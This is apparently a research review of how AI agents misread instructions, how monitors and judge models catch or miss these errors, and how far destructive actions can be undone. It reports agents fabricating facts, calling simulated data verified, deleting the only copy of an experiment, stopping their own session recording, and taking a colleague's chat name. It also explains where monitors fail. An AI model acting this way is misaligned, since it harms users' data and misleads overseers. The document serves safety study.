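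The examples vary a lot in how far the damage goes:

- **Web.** Someone asks for a product detail that the website doesn't have. The agent invents a plausible value and carries on, so anyone who uses the answer will be relying on a made-up fact.
- **Operating system.** The instruction is to change the permissions on files "except those of mine". The agent changes them on every file with one command. Undoing this requires a record of the old permissions, which the command doesn't keep.
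- **Robot arm.** The agent has to put a block in the mismatching bowl but puts it in the bowl of the same colour. Anyone who looks can see the error, and the robot can simply move the block.

All three are misreadings in the ordinary sense, but they aren't literal ones. "Except those of mine" and "mismatching" were part of the instruction, and the agent went against them. The churned-users case is much closer to a literal misreading, because the agent's definition of churn was compatible with what the user had written.

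Wang, Bai and colleagues explain that a partial understanding can look like success at first. The agent breaks the task into smaller pieces, leaves out a condition, and completes each piece properly. The omission may become apparent only after later steps have built on it, when it takes a lot of work to fix. This account of how a misreading spreads is plausible, but it is part of their definition of the category, and they do not measure how many later steps a typical misreading affects.

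In one of their recorded runs, an instruction error also stayed small. An agent had to report the total number of files and directories. It wrote both counts to a file, but gave only the number of files as its answer. The error affected one sentence, and the correct numbers were in the file.

HORIZON measures how success falls as tasks get longer. On the robot tasks, the GPT-5 model's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest. That decline combines every kind of failure, so it can't be used to estimate how far misreadings spread. The labels are fairly rough. The model's labels agreed well with a person's on 40 test runs (a kappa of 0.84), but two people's labels agreed less well with each other (0.61).

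### The nearest categories to a literal misreading

None of these studies isolates literal misreadings. The closest one can get is to ask which of their categories might contain some.

| Category | Study | How common | Could it include literal misreadings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise: acting on an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment | Zhao and colleagues | 30.7% of decisive errors | Yes, if the assumption concerns what the instruction means |
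| Specification neglect: ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | Zhao and colleagues | 14.9% of decisive errors | Rarely, because the agent went against the words |
| Misread the goal | Rahman and colleagues | Part of a family with 10.8% of all mistakes | Yes, alongside other misunderstandings |
| Guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking | Rahman and colleagues | None of 6,967 mistakes | Yes |
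| Defective brief that the agent could not have recognised | Wang, Wen and colleagues | 4 of 95 failed runs | Yes, if the brief left out what the person meant |

Specification neglect is close to the opposite of a literal misreading, since the requirement was in writing and the agent failed to follow it. A literal agent that kept its whole instruction in view would make fewer of these errors. The combined 45.6% for the first two rows therefore overstates the share of decisive errors that resemble literal misreadings.

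False premises are a better match, but many of them concern the computer rather than the instruction. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent understood that it had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the reply that `sudo` was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder under its own home directory. The path of that directory suggests that the agent was already running as the administrator and didn't need `sudo`.

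Literal misreadings could also account for more than 30.7% of decisive errors. If an agent didn't know what a phrase usually means in some profession, an annotator might have recorded a knowledge gap, the category that holds another 24.0%. Ordinary requests are also often vaguer than these instructions, which came from a benchmark whose creators wrote a test for each task and so had a reason to spell out what it would check.

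Rahman and colleagues included guessing at ambiguous instructions in their list of mistakes because they expected to see it, but they found no cases. Agents guess at ambiguous instructions often enough in other experiments, so these tasks probably contained few such instructions, or annotators didn't mark the guesses as mistakes. Two language models also agreed poorly on which detailed category a mistake belonged to (a kappa of 0.30), so even a count above zero would have been weak evidence.

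Zhao and colleagues observe that once an agent adopts a false premise, its later reasoning stays consistent but depends on that premise. The mapping suggests that a literal misreading should have the same effect, and that it should usually begin early, since an agent interprets its instruction before doing much else. The recovery rates are much harder to apply to literal misreadings, because these don't produce the failed commands and crashes that often alerted the agents in the study.

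### Tests written from the same reading

The best evidence for containment comes from software, where tests catch errors. Whether a test catches a misreading depends on who wrote it and what they knew. Suppose the agent with the customer accounts, before closing any, writes a test to check that no account on the list has an order dated 1 January or later. All 9,800 accounts pass. The test would catch a mistake in the database query, but it can't catch the misreading because it is based on the same misreading.

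The agent that built the shared folder in the wrong place made a similar check. It confirmed that all the access rules were in place, but it checked the folder it had made instead of the one the user had asked for. Wang, Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in teams of agents. Six of the 44 runs in which a check wrongly approved the work began with a garbled handover of the task. In such a case, a checking agent can confirm that the team has solved a different problem from the one the user set.

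Tests that people wrote before the run are more useful, because they can reflect an intention that the instruction leaves out. The company might already have a test that fails if the number of active customers drops by more than 5% in a day. If the agent ran that test after each batch of 200 closures, the test would pass after the first batch (2% of customers) but fail after the third (6%).

Much of the containment in software repair may therefore depend on tests that developers wrote earlier. An agent that repairs an established program often inherits such tests, but an agent that writes a new program or cleans up a customer database may have only the tests it writes itself. None of the studies compares recovery with inherited tests to recovery with tests the agent wrote, although that comparison would matter a good deal for misreadings.

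### Older models and newer ones

Most of these records come from models that are no longer the strongest. Zhao and colleagues gathered their runs from May 2025 onwards, and their agents passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and harness. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, solved 81.8% of tasks on a newer version of Terminal-Bench. Current agents probably avoid many of the failures in the older records, so the error rates in those records are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong today.

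The timing may be more stable. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the median decisive error comes about a quarter of the way through a run of median length. Using a different method, Shen and colleagues found the largest drop at 28% with Qwen3.6-27B and at 27% with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Neither Qwen model is among the strongest available.

Few failed runs from the leading models have been annotated. Rahman and colleagues studied biology runs from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but there were only 102 runs, and annotators marked only the first mistake in each. No set of annotated failures from the best models of late 2026 seems to be as large as the older collections. Labelling by models is not yet a good substitute, since *CatchBench* (2026) found that even recent models such as GPT-6 Astra miss the decisive step in about half of failed runs.

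Newer models may also fail for different reasons. Knowing software tools better should reduce failures from knowledge gaps and faulty commands, but it won't help an agent work out what a manager meant by "this year". If models improve at execution faster than at understanding intentions, misreadings will make up a larger share of failures, even if they become less common overall.

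## Tests of whether monitors and agents notice the error

Calling an error visible may mean that the record of the run contains a sign of it, that a reader would notice the sign, or that the reader would then act on it. In the run that closed 9,800 accounts, the record contained a clear sign at step 16, when the agent counted the open accounts and got 200. The agent read the number, did not treat it as a problem, and wrote its report. A literal error is easy to correct only if someone notices the sign and acts on it.

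### From a sign in the record to a correction

The user may see only the final report, which can omit the sign of an error. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people check web agents' work afterwards, describes an agent that reports finding a product that meets every constraint. The agent had failed to apply the right filters and missed a qualifying option. The user can discover this only by reviewing the agent's actions.

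Agents often see evidence of an error and fail to act on it. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and agents ignored it in 88% of those cases. In 32 runs the evidence was already in the record when the error entered the run. In 41 it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

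An agent, tool or checking program flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of those responses removed part of the error and none removed all of it, typically because the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it would leave out any run that such a response had saved, which makes the absence of full corrections less surprising.

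Agents notice obvious errors more often than subtle ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Obada Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%. In 38.5% of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent never noticed its first mistake. When nothing had visibly broken, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. A literal misreading usually causes no visible failure, so an agent is unlikely to catch its own.

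### A monitor that reads along

Another model could monitor the run as it happens and raise an alarm. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as such a monitor on 300 failed and 300 successful terminal runs. They cut the runs off at various points to produce 2,659 partial records, and asked the monitor whether each run had already passed lock-in, without telling it how the run ended. In one condition they gave it only the name of the task, and in the other they added the task's core requirements.

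Given only the name, the monitor flagged 18.2% of the cases in which the run had locked in. Giving it the requirements raised this share, called recall, to 28.8%. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time.

The median warning time was zero, meaning the alarm typically came at lock-in, not earlier. This is partly because Zhao and colleagues asked whether the run had already locked in, so even a monitor that always answered correctly would have given no advance warning. An alarm at lock-in can still be early enough. In the account run, it would have come one step before the first closure. The low recall is a bigger problem, since the monitor missed about 71% of cases even when it had the requirements.

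The 82% would also be lower in ordinary use, because half of the runs in the test had failed. On early parts of successful runs, the monitor raised a false alarm 2% to 3% of the time. If only 50 runs in 1,000 went wrong and the monitor checked each run once, a recall of 28.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% would produce about 14 correct alarms and 24 false ones. Less than 40% of the alarms would then be correct.

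### Errors that only the requirements reveal

The value of the requirements depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Recall with task name only | Recall with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premises | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gaps | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirements | 3% | 22% |

Zhao and colleagues call a failure self-revealing if it shows in the agent's own behaviour. An agent that keeps trying to reach an unresponsive server is obviously in trouble, whatever its task. A specification-relative failure looks like normal work. If an agent renames a file that was supposed to keep its original name, the commands all succeed, and only someone who knows the requirement can recognise the error.

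A literal misreading shows up as an error only when the agent's behaviour is compared with what the instruction meant. A reader who didn't know that the manager meant twelve months would see nothing odd in that behaviour.

A literal misreading is also harder to catch than the specification-relative errors in this test, because the researchers could give the monitor those requirements in writing, while the manager's twelve-month requirement was not written anywhere. The 3% recall for ignored requirements may therefore be the closest available figure for a literal misreading. That figure could be too low, since a capable monitor can sometimes guess an unstated requirement.

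### A second reader with the same words

A monitor that gets the manager's sentence along with the record still has to interpret the sentence, and it may interpret it as the agent did. Adding a second check reduces the chance of a miss only as far as the two checks fail on different cases:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the agent's own check and the monitor each miss half of all misreadings, and their misses are unrelated, 25% of misreadings get past both. If the monitor instead misses 90% of the cases that the agent missed, 45% get past both, so the monitor adds very little.

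Some evidence suggests that models share errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that errors in code written by language models cluster, whereas those of human programmers are more varied. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) removed important details from programming tasks. In one task, the missing sentence guaranteed that a stack of cards would never be empty. The model, which had solved the full version, did not notice the gap or ask about it, and wrote code based on a wrong interpretation. A monitor given the same shortened task would have no sentence in it to show that the interpretation was wrong.

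But models don't always read an ambiguous sentence the same way. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that a model given the same ambiguous request several times often wrote incompatible programs, in one example because of the phrase "filtered by". The models were poor at identifying which part of the request caused the differences, but software could still detect the disagreement and flag it. Before the agent closed anything, five fresh copies of a model could each turn the manager's sentence into a filter. If each copy had an independent 20% chance of choosing twelve months, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The agent would then see a list of 1,500 names as well as lists of 9,800, and would have a reason to ask. If all five copies always chose the calendar year, their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

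Some methods treat agreement as evidence of correctness. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) keeps model-written tests that agree with independently generated code. The method addresses a real problem. Annotators examined 100 invalid tests and found that 28 checked for behaviour nobody had requested and 15 were based on a misunderstanding of the description's logic. But a test that required twelve months would also seem to check for something nobody had requested, so the method might discard the one test that could catch the misreading.

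### Six frontier models as judges

Rahman and colleagues gave six models the complete record of each run in TRAVERSE, along with the task description and a definition of an error. Seeing the whole run in hindsight should make errors easier to find. The models had to name the step with the first mistake or answer that there was none. The table shows how often they found the exact step in failed runs, and how often they said that failed and correct software runs contained a mistake. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

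| Judge | Exact step, software | Exact step, computer use | Failed software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | about 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | about 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% | about 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% | about 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | about 34% |
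| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | about 17% |

No model found the first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. The models did better on the much shorter biology runs, where GPT-5.5 found it 63% of the time.

Finding the exact step is a strict test, and human annotators sometimes disagree about which step it is. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the labelled mistake in about half of the runs in both areas, which may be close enough for someone repairing a run. Newer models are probably better at this, though the *CatchBench* results suggest they still miss many mistakes.

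Rahman and colleagues say it is much easier to detect that a run went wrong than to find where. On computer use, the best judge scored 88.2% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but flagging every run would have scored about 86% because three quarters of the runs had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the failures but also flagged roughly 80% of the correct runs, so a user who got its warnings every morning would soon stop reading them. On software, where about half of the runs had failed, GPT-5.5 was the only one of the six judges to beat flagging everything.

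### Scout, a small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, to judge each step of a run. Scout has 4 billion parameters and is based on the open-weight reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Its training data came from 1,904 software and computer-use runs in which people had labelled every step correct or incorrect. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these labels, had it write an explanation for each step, and discarded any explanation whose verdicts did not match the labels. Scout first learned to imitate the explanations. It then wrote its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded verdicts that matched the human labels.

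The reward had to avoid an easy trick. Most steps are correct, so a model that approves everything is usually right. If the reward were the average of the model's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones, approving everything in a failed run would earn 0.5. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the two instead. For a failed run, the reward is

r = 0.7 × (share of correct steps approved × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 × v,

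where v is 1 if the model correctly decides that the run contains a mistake and 0 if it doesn't. Approving everything now earns nothing. In a run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones, a model that approves 24 of the correct steps and catches 2 of the wrong ones earns about 0.71. For a run without mistakes, the model gets the step part of the reward only if it approves every step.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout finds the first mistake more accurately than the frontier judges, and that it can locate mistakes in biology runs, which were not in its training data. They also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing from five attempts per task raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose instead, the rate was 84.3%. Scout's gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software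 repair tasks (75.6% to 78.0%), and on the biology tasks (50.1% to 53.2%).

This is good evidence that a cheap model can learn to check agents well. But choosing the best attempt requires running the task several times, which a company can't do on its live database if the task is to close customers' accounts. It could run the attempts on copies of the database, but if the agent took "this year" to mean the calendar year every time, none of the attempts would be correct.

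Scout's training labels are also poorly suited to training a monitor to catch misreadings. Annotators judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, so they could reasonably have approved the date filter, and a model trained on their labels would learn to approve it too.

*Error Trace Regression* compares each step of a run with a reference set of healthy runs to find anomalies. It identified the step that caused the failure with a sensitivity of 0.81 on three agent benchmarks. A literal misreading could also go undetected by this method. The same instruction run on 31 December would have produced a healthy run with almost the same steps. The January run is unusual in the length of its list, so the comparison would have to include how much each action changes.

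### Which checks would have reached the error

For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues estimated which kinds of check could have detected the error and reached the part of the system it affected. They also chose the most direct check for each run.

| Check | Could have reached the error | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
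| Task contract fixed at the start, with goals, limits and permissions | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review of proposed effects and evidence | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

Claude, a language model, estimated these figures by reading the records, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. The figures therefore show where a check could have been applied, and it would probably have prevented a smaller share of the failures. The judges in TRAVERSE had the whole record and still missed many mistakes.

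The ranking of checks might also be different for literal misreadings, since very few of the 95 errors began with a defective brief. Recording sources ranked first as the most direct check because so many of these agents had made facts up, but the agent with the customer accounts made nothing up. Recording sources would have traced "this year" to the manager, and checking beliefs against the environment would have confirmed that the listed customers had placed no orders since 1 January.

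A task contract would catch the error only if it added information to the original sentence. If the manager had written "I expect about 1,500 accounts", the agent or a simple program could have stopped when the list contained 9,800. An independent judge would need similar information, or enough knowledge of the business to see that closing 98% of the accounts makes no sense.

### What automatic review already does well

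There is good evidence that cheap automatic review makes a human watcher unnecessary when the danger is apparent from the action itself.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews risky actions before they happen, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session that included a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The human rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

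Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own projects at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many of them hardly look, and it is easy to improve on a person who approves every prompt.

Automatic review of finished work has improved too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for web tasks that agrees with human labels about as often as people agree with one another. It wrongly approves 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier systems. It writes criteria from the task description, checks the screenshots against each one, and separately checks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an added warranty. A company could use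 a verifier like this to warn users when an agent's confident final report is wrong.

### What a reviewer would need to know about intent

Both systems are weaker when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, the classifier had to determine whether a user's request to "Clean up the PR" covered overwriting the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

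The classifier needs the user's words. When Anthropic showed it only the agent's actions, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked ones that users had plainly asked for. It can also stop some misreadings without identifying the right meaning. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request is vague and the deletion can't be undone.

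"Close the accounts of customers with no orders this year" is much less vague because it names the action and the target, so the classifier could reasonably treat the closures as agreed to by the manager. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because text returned by tools could contain instructions planted by an attacker. This precaution is sensible, but it hides the most useful clue, a database result showing that the company has only 10,000 accounts. The classifier's input could still show the agent closing 980 accounts at a time.

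Rosset and colleagues' verifier writes its list of criteria from the task description alone. They worked to remove "phantom" criteria, which the task never stated, because these penalise agents unfairly. A rule that the agent must keep customers who ordered in December would look like a phantom criterion. The verifier might still catch the mistake at its last stage, which checks whether a reasonable user would regard the task as done. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that users differ on this. For example, some would accept an answer that names only one of a conference's two venues, and others wouldn't.

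A reviewer would therefore do better if it knew what the instruction leaves out: why the manager wants the accounts closed, roughly how many should be closed, and which customers must keep theirs. Some of this may be in old emails or company policies, which the reviewer could search. The manager would have to supply the rest, and could do so in a minute before leaving. The reviewer would also need to see how many accounts the agent is going to close before it closes them.

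That minute might be best spent reading the agent's plan. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans for many reasons, but they do seem to read them. The manager, who wrote "no orders this year", would probably approve a plan that repeated the phrase, but would probably reject one that read "close 9,800 of 10,000 accounts, including every customer whose last order was in December".

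## Audits of actions that cannot be undone

If nobody catches a misreading in time, the lasting damage depends on what the agent changed and whether anyone can change it back.

### What makes an action reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, which apply to the customer accounts as follows.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
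| No effect | Nothing | Looking up each customer's last order |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved copy | Changing an internal label after saving the old one |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Cancelling a discount that the company can replace with a credit |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing an account that only support staff can reopen |
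| Irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing the customer, or erasing the only copy of an order history |

An action can be undone only if the earlier state was fully recorded, whoever is undoing the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. Closing an account can fail the last condition even if the company has perfect backups, because a customer who couldn't log in may already have bought from a competitor.

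An action's name is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

They also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. The labels are rough. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, he agreed with about half, moved 67 to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one. The counts also don't measure how often agents use each tool.

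### State-changing steps and failed runs

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether some steps matter more than others to a run's success. They studied τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. For each run, they counted the steps that changed state, such as cancelling a booking, and the steps that didn't, such as looking one up. They compared both counts with those of a successful run on the same task and estimated how much each extra or missing step lowered the odds of success.

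| Model | Airline, state-changing step | Airline, other step | Shop, state-changing step | Shop, other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% lower odds | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

Based on the GPT-5 airline figures, an agent that normally succeeds 80% of the time would succeed 34% of the time with one extra or missing state-changing step, and 79% of the time with one extra or missing lookup. Only 14% to 18% of all steps changed anything, so most of the risk was in a small part of each run.

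Some of this difference comes from the scoring. τ-Bench mainly compares the final database with the correct one, so an extra cancellation almost guarantees failure, while an extra lookup can't directly cause a failure.

The method also counts steps regardless of what they do. The agent that closed 9,800 accounts did so in ten batches. If another agent had understood the manager and closed the right 1,500 accounts in ten batches of 150, both runs would have had the same number of closing steps. The evidence from *SABER* is a good reason to check state-changing steps first, but it doesn't measure the harm from misreadings.

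### Asking before every change

Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard uses a second model to check each action before the agent takes it. If the action would change something, this model reminds the agent of the relevant rules, describes the action to the user in plain language, and asks the user to confirm it. It also condenses the conversation so that old confirmations don't crowd out relevant information.

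One example illustrates the two main parts, a reminder of the rule and a request for confirmation. A customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow. An agent that gets only the reminder follows the rule but cancels the reservation, which the customer never wanted. An agent that must also ask for confirmation learns that the customer would rather keep the flight.

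On a corrected version of the airline tasks, the safeguard raised success from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. On the shop tasks, it raised success by 10.8 points for Qwen3-Thinking but lowered it by 1.3 points for Claude.

In an unattended run, nobody is there to confirm an action, but the reminders still work. On the airline tasks, reminders alone raised Qwen3-Thinking's success by 10 points, about as much as confirmation alone. On software repairs, where there was no user to ask, success rose only from 42.6% to 45.1%. Reminders would do little for a literal misreading, since the agent already has the manager's instruction, "no orders this year".

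The corrected tasks also leave out many of the situations that lead to misreadings. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail, and they filled it in. One user, for example, had to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file. The added details make the benchmark fairer but less informative about unclear instructions.

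Requiring an agent to ask before every risky action could stop many unattended runs. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs of ordinary tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the agent had to ask before any action that was not simply restorable, 651 of the 770 successful runs (85%) would have paused at least once. A rule limited to high-severity actions would have paused 59%. Most of the tasks resembled customer service, in which the agent usually has to change something, so the figures may be lower for other work.

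Agents can also question their own actions. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent writes down what might be wrong with a proposed change, then looks for evidence before making it. This raised the success rate on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, to 84.7%, 14.9 points above the best alternative. The paper acknowledges that the method can't resolve an ambiguous instruction. The agent may keep raising the same doubt, which the paper suggests treating as a signal to ask the user. That would help only if the agent had noticed the ambiguity, for example that "this year" might not mean the calendar year.

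### Irreversible harm in solved runs

Rahman and colleagues audited the 2,518 runs behind TRAVERSE for unsafe actions, including runs in which the agent had solved its task. A language model read each suspicious run in full and judged whether the action was necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65 actions. All of them were unnecessary, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. The most common were file overwrites (19), data deletions (17) and destroyed databases (13). Many happened late in long runs, when the agent was running out of space and cleared files to keep going. One agent stopped the process that was recording its session, and the run still counted as solved.

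Human annotators had labelled 54% of these steps correct. The annotators were looking for steps that led away from a solution, and a destructive action can help an agent finish its task. A simple keyword search would have missed 77% of the actions.

In one run, an agent building a software project got the error "No space left on device". It deleted the largest directory and completed the build. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, but the run counted as solved.

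The agent needed disk space, and deleting the largest directory freed the most. It didn't check what the directory contained or whether another copy existed. Deleting the directory would have been harmless if it had held downloaded packages, which the agent could have downloaded again. Moving the directory to a recycle bin wouldn't have solved the space problem, since files there usually still take up disk space.

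The deletion resembles a literal misreading because the instruction left out something the person cared about, and the agent did exactly what the instruction required. It is not a clear case, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The mistake was local, as it took one command and affected one directory, but it wasn't visible in the finished build and nobody could correct it afterwards.

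Such cases were rare, with flagged actions affecting at most 2.6% of runs. The two judging models disagreed on how many of the roughly 1,150 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. One counted 3 (0.3%) and the other 14 (1.2%). The rate on real computers could be quite different, because their contents differ from those of test environments and most of these runs came from 2025 models.

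### How rollback works

Many agent systems can return to an earlier point in a run, which usually works like this:

1. The software saves a checkpoint, which contains the conversation so far and sometimes copies of files.
2. The agent carries on, and may change files, databases or outside services.
3. Someone discovers an error and chooses a checkpoint from before it happened.
4. The software restores what it saved, and the agent continues from there.

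*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs from the changes it has made in the world. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's beliefs, but it reverses those changes only if the checkpoint covers them. As *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts it, removing turns from the prompt undoes "neither a file write nor an outbound request".

Rollback also depends on someone noticing the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and listed controls that could have both detected and reached the error. They listed checkpoints for only one run, because a checkpoint doesn't detect anything.

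Even if someone had found the error, restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of those runs. In most of the others, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or brief again. In four runs, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore doesn't reach, which would probably happen more often with agents that work on live accounts.

Rolling back a literal misreading may even remove the evidence that the instruction was a problem. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, which documents a feature of its agent-building software, says that after a rewind the model "effectively forgets" the steps in between. The agent with the customer accounts would forget that it had found only 200 accounts open, which was the clearest sign that something was wrong. The manager would have to rewrite the instruction as well as rewind the run.

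### Doing the same thing twice

A restored agent may also repeat actions whose effects are still in place. Ordinary programs guard against this by attaching a reference number to each request. If a program crashes and sends the same payment again, the bank recognises the number and ignores the second request. A restored language model writes a new request, often with a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

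Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank and Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The agent paid twice in all ten trials when they restored it to a checkpoint from before a transfer, and never paid twice without a restore. Ten trials in one set-up can't show how common the problem is, but the researchers also found reports of related problems in all twelve agent frameworks they surveyed, including one in which agents had sent duplicate emails.

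One proposal is to keep a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's memory and compare each new request with it, though its proponents have not built this yet. Such a log could stop the agent from emailing 9,800 customers a second time, but it wouldn't prevent the first round of emails.

### The agent that took a colleague's name

Both problems with rollback apply to the agent that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" in the simulated software company, wrote to the wrong colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply. It could change the name because it was logged in to the company chat as an administrator.

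If someone had restored the agent to the step before it renamed its account, it would have forgotten the change, but the chat system would still have listed the account as Alex Turner. The agent might then have searched the directory for Alex and found its own account.

An administrator who knew about the new name could change it back in a minute. The message is harder to undo, because a real colleague might already have read and acted on it. A restored agent that chose the same plan might have sent it again.

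### Where undo works well

Undo works best when a system keeps old versions and nobody has built on the new one. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with Git, which stores a project's history as a series of commits, or saved sets of changes. Undoing an ordinary commit restored everything they measured. But if a colleague had since added a commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place.

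They found a similar problem with text files. They simulated someone else editing a file after an agent had, then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file always erased the later work too. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file for a person to sort out.

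Reversible actions can therefore get harder to undo while nobody is watching. If the company discovers the account closures after a week and restores last week's database, it loses a week of orders. It would do better to reopen only the 8,300 accounts that the agent should have left alone. This is fairly easy because the literal agent applied one clear rule and saved the list of names. The company can use the list to reopen every account with an order in the past twelve months. If an agent had instead judged each customer separately, someone might have to review its decisions one by one.

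Staging avoids the need for undo by holding changes back until someone approves them, as Holloran does with pull requests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding outside actions in a buffer for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. The agent with the customer accounts could queue its emails overnight. A manager who found 9,800 waiting in the morning could delete them and lose only a night's work.

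Delayed deletion is useful when the agent has to act straight away. The company could close an account immediately but keep its history for 30 days before erasing it. This works only if someone notices the mistake within the 30 days, and a customer who shops only in December may not try to log in until the following winter. Waghmare and Sufi include a field for such undo windows in their labels, but they didn't test whether the windows are long enough. There seems to be little other research on this.

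### What agent products can undo

Undo features in current agent products mostly cover file edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before every user prompt and keeps the file copies for about 30 days by default. Rewinding to a checkpoint doesn't undo changes that the agent made to files through terminal commands, or most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts). Agents often delete directories with terminal commands, so rewinding probably couldn't have recovered the lost experiment. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control such as Git for permanent history.

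One checkpoint per prompt suits a conversation better than an unattended run. Someone who gives the agent a single instruction and leaves for the night will have only one checkpoint, from before the agent started. Returning to it would discard the agent's good edits along with the bad ones.

Developers who run Claude through their own programs have to turn checkpoints on, according to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*. In Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, checkpoints disappear when the session ends, possibly before anyone has looked at the work. Google's rewind feature restores the session's own data but leaves developers to restore outside systems.

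These examples come from only three companies, and there doesn't seem to be a systematic survey of undo in agent products. Rollback is also uncommon in research on agents that run continuously. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of that research, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works (6%).

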